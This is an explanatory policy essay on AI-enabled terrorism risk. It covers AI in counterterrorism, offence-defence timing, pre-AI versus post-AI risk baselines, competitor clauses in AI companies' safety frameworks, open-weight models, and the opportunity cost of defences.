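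In their CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian describe a much wider range of uses. AI can look for suspicious purchases and unusual journeys or financial transactions, and connect records from separate databases. It can search social media for people who praise attacks or try to recruit others. It can also transcribe a phone call, translate it and give it a threat score, or follow a vehicle through drone and satellite images.

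These tools should work best against groups, whose members phone each other and send money. A lone actor who buys ordinary things and talks to nobody leaves much less evidence for them to connect. However, many lone attackers post about their plans or grievances, and AI can read far more posts than a team of analysts could.

Little public evidence shows how many attacks these tools have prevented. The CSIS brief describes what the tools can do but doesn't count the plots they uncovered. Agencies have good reasons to keep their methods secret, but they also have an interest in making expensive systems sound effective. START's data show that surveillance foils plots, but not how much AI helps. A fair test would compare the tips AI ranked highest with those experienced staff would have picked from the same set.

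Using AI to predict who will commit violence puts civil liberties at risk. Byman and Subrahmanian stress that a high score doesn't mean somebody will commit violence, and that officials may trust the score even when the evidence behind it is weak. Poorly designed systems could amplify discrimination. Governments may also accept weaker evidence against foreigners entering the country than in a criminal investigation of a citizen. They call the misuse of AI in the name of counterterrorism one of the greatest long-term dangers, because a system built to find terrorists can also track political opponents.

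Byman and Subrahmanian recommend review by judges and independent audits under government oversight, rather than reliance on the companies' assurances. These checks would slow some investigations, but they would also produce evidence about whether the tools work, which both supporters and critics should want.

### Who adapts first?

Which side gets a new tool first can matter more than which side wins in the end. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, if each side finds two by hand, the attacker is left with 1.6 usable flaws on average. A new AI tool can find eight of the ten.

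| Who has the tool | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.6 |
| Only the attacker | 6.4 |
| Only the defender | 0.4 |
| Both | 1.6 |

Once both sides have the tool, the attacker is no better off than before. But if the attacker gets it first, they have four times as many usable flaws until defenders catch up, and catching up doesn't undo the damage. This is the main argument for giving defenders early access to the most capable models.

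Early access is much less useful when acting on a problem takes longer than finding it. A hospital can learn of a new danger today and still wait months for the money to deal with it. The police need training and often new legal powers. Even OpenAI, which could change its referral criteria without anyone's permission, relaxed them only after it closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account. Better criteria don't help with old cases unless someone reviews those cases again.

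Optimists can point out that defenders have usually caught up. Tabarrok's essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* relied partly on a graph showing no clear long-run trend in the rate of deaths in conflict. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the offense-defense balance. Countries may avoid war because their weapons have become too destructive, so deaths can stay low even when attack has become easier. And lone attackers kill so few people compared with wars that a large change in what they can do would hardly show on the graph.

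The delay may also recur. If attackers can use a new model within weeks and defenders need a year to adjust, each new model puts defenders behind again before they have dealt with the last one. Software companies could escape this by finding nearly all their flaws, leaving little for a better tool to find, but people who guard crowds can't reach a point where so few weaknesses remain.

The harm from a delay depends on the weapon. If the police took an extra year to learn how lone attackers with knives were using chatbots, dozens of people might die, but investigators would learn something from each case that applied to the next. With a contagious disease, the first successful attack could kill millions before anyone had a vaccine.

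## Against which baseline should a new AI model be judged?

Before a company releases a new model, it has to decide whether the model would increase the danger from attackers by too much. The answer depends on what the company compares the model with. A model may be far more useful to an attacker than a search engine but add almost nothing to what last year's models could do.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, names the two main choices. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models that people can already use. The paper's review of AI companies' safety policies found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they meant.

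A 2025 survey by the Frontier Model Forum shows that companies chose different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before taking safeguards into account. Meta asked whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible, beyond what people could do with existing tools, including other companies' best models. Amazon compared its models with public research and "existing tools", which may include other AI. Two companies could therefore get the same test results and disagree about whether a model was dangerous.

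The pre-AI baseline is hard to pin down. Cheap drones would have improved after 2023 even if AI had not, so anyone who compares today's threat with the threat in 2023 will attribute to AI some changes it didn't cause. The better comparison is with today's world without AI, which nobody can observe. Even in a trial with volunteers, it is hard to get a baseline without AI, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Unless the researchers block those answers, the volunteers who are given "only the internet" can use some AI too.

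### Ten small increases

The ICML paper warns that, with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose that companies release a series of models, each of which adds 10% to the risk that existed just before its release. After n models,

**risk = starting risk × 1.1^n**

| Models released | Added by the latest model | Risk compared with the world before AI |
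|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 10% | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 10% | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 10% | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 10% | 6.7 times |

Under a rule that no model may raise the risk by more than 25%, a company using the pre-AI baseline would reject the third model, which brings the total increase to 33%, while a company using the post-AI baseline would accept all twenty, because each raises the risk by only 10% over the model before it. Each model also adds more expected deaths than the last. If the starting risk is ten expected deaths a year, the first model adds one a year and the tenth adds 2.4.

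If each new model is compared only with those already released, many small increases in risk can add up, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". A stricter limit on each model doesn't solve the problem, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. Twenty models that each add 4.9% would all pass a 5% limit, but together they raise the risk about as much as ten that each add 10%.

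The example assumes that every model adds some risk. A model that only matches one already on the market may add very little, and defenders may reduce the risk between releases. Ordinary attacks already succeed fairly often, so increases in their success rate have less room to accumulate.

The paper recommends that companies state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest, because no company is responsible for the total. If ten companies had released one model each, each could truthfully say it had added only 10%.

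### Clauses about competitors

Some companies go further and reserve the right to weaken their own safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI study by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), examined the safety frameworks that 13 AI developers had published by October 2025. At least six of the developers referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

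In April 2025, OpenAI added one of the most explicit clauses on responding to competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI (2026) stated in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

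Anthropic has changed its approach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". It also allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

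Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a change in the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had. The part of the policy that matters most for lone actors covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and there Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its present protections whatever competitors do.

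Anthropic can still argue that a model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. But if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk assessment must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose "significant risks in absolute terms", even if their marginal contribution is small. Publishing estimates of both the absolute and the marginal risk would largely address the ICML paper's concern, provided the company is candid about the absolute risk.

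### Would one company's restraint change anything?

The argument for these clauses is that an attacker can try another chatbot when one refuses. If a competitor's equally capable model answers the same question, a refusal may inconvenience honest biologists without stopping the attacker. Anthropic adds that if careful companies paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies would also lose some of their ability to do safety research.

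Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real. They were unhappy at first that Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause, but came to think it was better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, since the announcement could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports that go with them.

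The argument works only if attackers would switch to a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

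The known cases suggest that its doubts are justified. The attackers in Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge used ChatGPT, although anyone could already download models with no working safeguards. Suppose that 90 of 100 would-be attackers use the most popular chatbot and 10 use an obscure one that answers anything. If the popular chatbot drops its safeguards because the obscure one has none, the number of attackers using a model without safeguards rises from 10 to 100. A company that looked only at the riskiest available model would miss this change, because that model stayed the same.

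A company also has to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work. Companies struggle to measure either one even for their own models. Outsiders can't see some safeguards, such as account monitoring. A company under commercial pressure also has an incentive to conclude that its competitor's safeguards are worse.

Critics also object on moral grounds. If a laboratory were so careless that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of another laboratory just as careless wouldn't make the first one's conduct acceptable. Williams and colleagues make a similar comparison with aviation, where an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. Courts may not accept the excuse either. In some countries, a worker who developed cancer after working in several asbestos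 mines can hold each owner liable, even if exposure at the other mines would have been enough to cause the disease.

Critics add that there are only three to ten leading developers, so each must account for a substantial share of the total risk. This doesn't follow when the total is very high. If each of three developers independently had an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would raise the chance of at least one catastrophe from 96% to 99.2%, or only 3.2 percentage points. But if each had a 1% chance, the third would raise the total from about 2% to about 3%, and so account for about a third of it. The defence that one developer adds little risk is therefore strongest when the risk from the others is already very high.

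Another reply is that people who work at these companies justify their work by the belief that their company makes a good outcome more likely, not by pointing to a small marginal risk. That may describe their motives accurately, but a less scrupulous management could still use the clauses.

Both sides describe a collective problem. A company's restraint may achieve little if nobody copies it, and its carelessness can lead others to lower their standards. A rule that applied to every developer would remove both difficulties, but until there is one, restraint is voluntary. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy doesn't make holding a model back conditional on competitors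 doing the same.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company can strengthen weakened safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on an open-weight model it has released, because people already have copies of the files and can strip out the safeguards. Each release that improves on earlier open-weight models therefore raises the post-AI baseline permanently.

This makes the order of releases important. Suppose one company releases an open-weight model that is 10% riskier than anything before it. A second company can then release a similar model and argue, correctly, that it has added almost nothing. A third can use both as the baseline for a model that is another 10% riskier. If all the models in the example of ten releases were closed, a government could bring much of the risk back down by ordering the companies to tighten their safeguards, but it would need another way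 to reduce the risk if they were open.

The danger may fade even if the files are permanent. A model that finds flaws in today's software will be less useful to a hacker once people have installed the fixes. Defences against disease take much longer to build, so a model that could guide someone through making a virus might remain dangerous for many years.

Companies already use open-weight models as a reference point. Microsoft's framework, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, considers the uplift a model gives beyond "currently available open-weights models". Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 allows weaker protection against theft for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. This is the most convincing use of a post-AI baseline, because nobody needs to steal a model if they can download one just as good. The European Union's code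 of practice for AI companies also seems to allow the comparison for security against theft, though Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows it for other safeguards.

The availability of open-weight models is a weaker reason for a commercial chatbot to stop refusing dangerous requests. Running a large open-weight model takes suitable hardware or a rented server, and some patience, so many people who could switch won't bother. The best closed models are also more capable. If the gap on hacking tasks is about four months, as The Decoder estimates, safeguards on the newest closed model restrict access to abilities that no open-weight model yet offers. By the time one catches up, the companies will probably have a newer model to safeguard.

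A company deciding whether to publish a model's files can't rely only on how the model performs at the time, because other people may later improve it or combine it with tools that don't exist yet. The company can't undo publication, so when the evidence is unclear, it has more reason to wait than a company that can withdraw its model.

### What a high or low baseline means for policy

If individuals can already do a lot of damage without AI, that is a good reason to reduce the threat, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to think AI hardly matters. Some measures would be worth considering even if AI progress stopped, because they also work against attackers who don't use AI. Spare equipment shortens a power cut whether or not the saboteur used AI to plan it. Checks on who buys explosive materials can stop a bomber who learned from a manual, a friend or an AI model.

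A high baseline doesn't make additional uplift harmless, though, because the same percentage increase kills more people when the baseline is higher. A 20% rise in terrorism deaths would mean about 11 more a year in Western countries but more than 1,100 more worldwide, where the baseline is nearly a hundred times as high.

The size of AI's effect matters more for decisions about the models. If a chatbot only saves an attacker an evening of searching, strict refusals will prevent few attacks and get in the way of many novelists and chemistry students. If it can replace a virologist, the same refusals could be worth a lot of inconvenience, and so could delaying an open-weight release. The effect differs so much between weapons that applying one level of strictness to every dangerous subject would be a mistake.

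Physical defences are a safer investment when nobody knows how large AI's effect will be, but they can't protect every crowd or stop a new disease straight away. A government that relied on them alone would be betting that AI doesn't help much with the attacks they can't stop.

### The cost of preparing for the wrong attack

Some terrorism researchers think that governments already focus too much on hypothetical AI attacks. They argue mainly that money and officials' time are limited, so whatever a government spends on AI-enabled terrorism, it can't spend on other counter-terrorism work. Hostile states and organised criminals may also misuse AI in ways that are more likely and more damaging than AI-enabled terrorism.

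These researchers also worry that the more often people hear about a danger, the more plausible it seems, and the more they talk about it. Fear that terrorists would acquire weapons of mass destruction was part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. A few years later, political leaders warned of devastating cyberattacks by terrorists. Those have still not happened, but in the meantime attackers killed people with knives and vehicles.

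The history is a good reason to be wary of confident predictions. It is weaker evidence about a catastrophic weapon, because many years without an attack would be likely even if the risk had risen a hundredfold. The researchers accept that counter-terrorism has to consider unlikely disasters. The disagreement is about how much to spend on them, and it is hard to settle because the benefit may be too small to measure. Suppose a government can either prevent two knife murders a year or lower the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by two in a million. Both choices save two lives a year on average. The police might be able to show that they had prevented the murders, but nobody could measure such a small change in the chance of an attack.

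The argument applies best to public money and officials' attention. AI companies pay for most of the safeguards on their own models, so removing a filter at OpenAI wouldn't fund any more police officers. Safeguards have other drawbacks, including refusals that obstruct legitimate research, but those don't use up the counter-terrorism budget.

Amodei had already responded to a related suggestion, that governments could stop biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA instead of restricting AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he supports mandatory screening, which would reduce the risk with or without AI, but thinks AI models would still need safeguards. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system for such an attack "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place".

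Each side gets something right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a type of attack would cause an expected 100 deaths a year with no defences. Safeguards on AI models would stop 90% of attempts, and screening would independently stop 90% of the rest.

| Defences | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Safeguards only | 10 |
| Screening only | 10 |
| Both | 1 |

Using both defences is safest, as Amodei argues, but the first prevents 90 deaths and the second only nine more. If the second is expensive, the money might save more lives elsewhere, which supports the argument from opportunity cost.

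A second defence prevents more deaths if the first might fail completely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model, which would make the companies' safeguards useless. With safeguards alone, the expected toll is 55 deaths a year, halfway between 10 if they work and 100 if they don't. Adding screening cuts the toll to 5.5, so screening now prevents about 50 deaths a year instead of nine.
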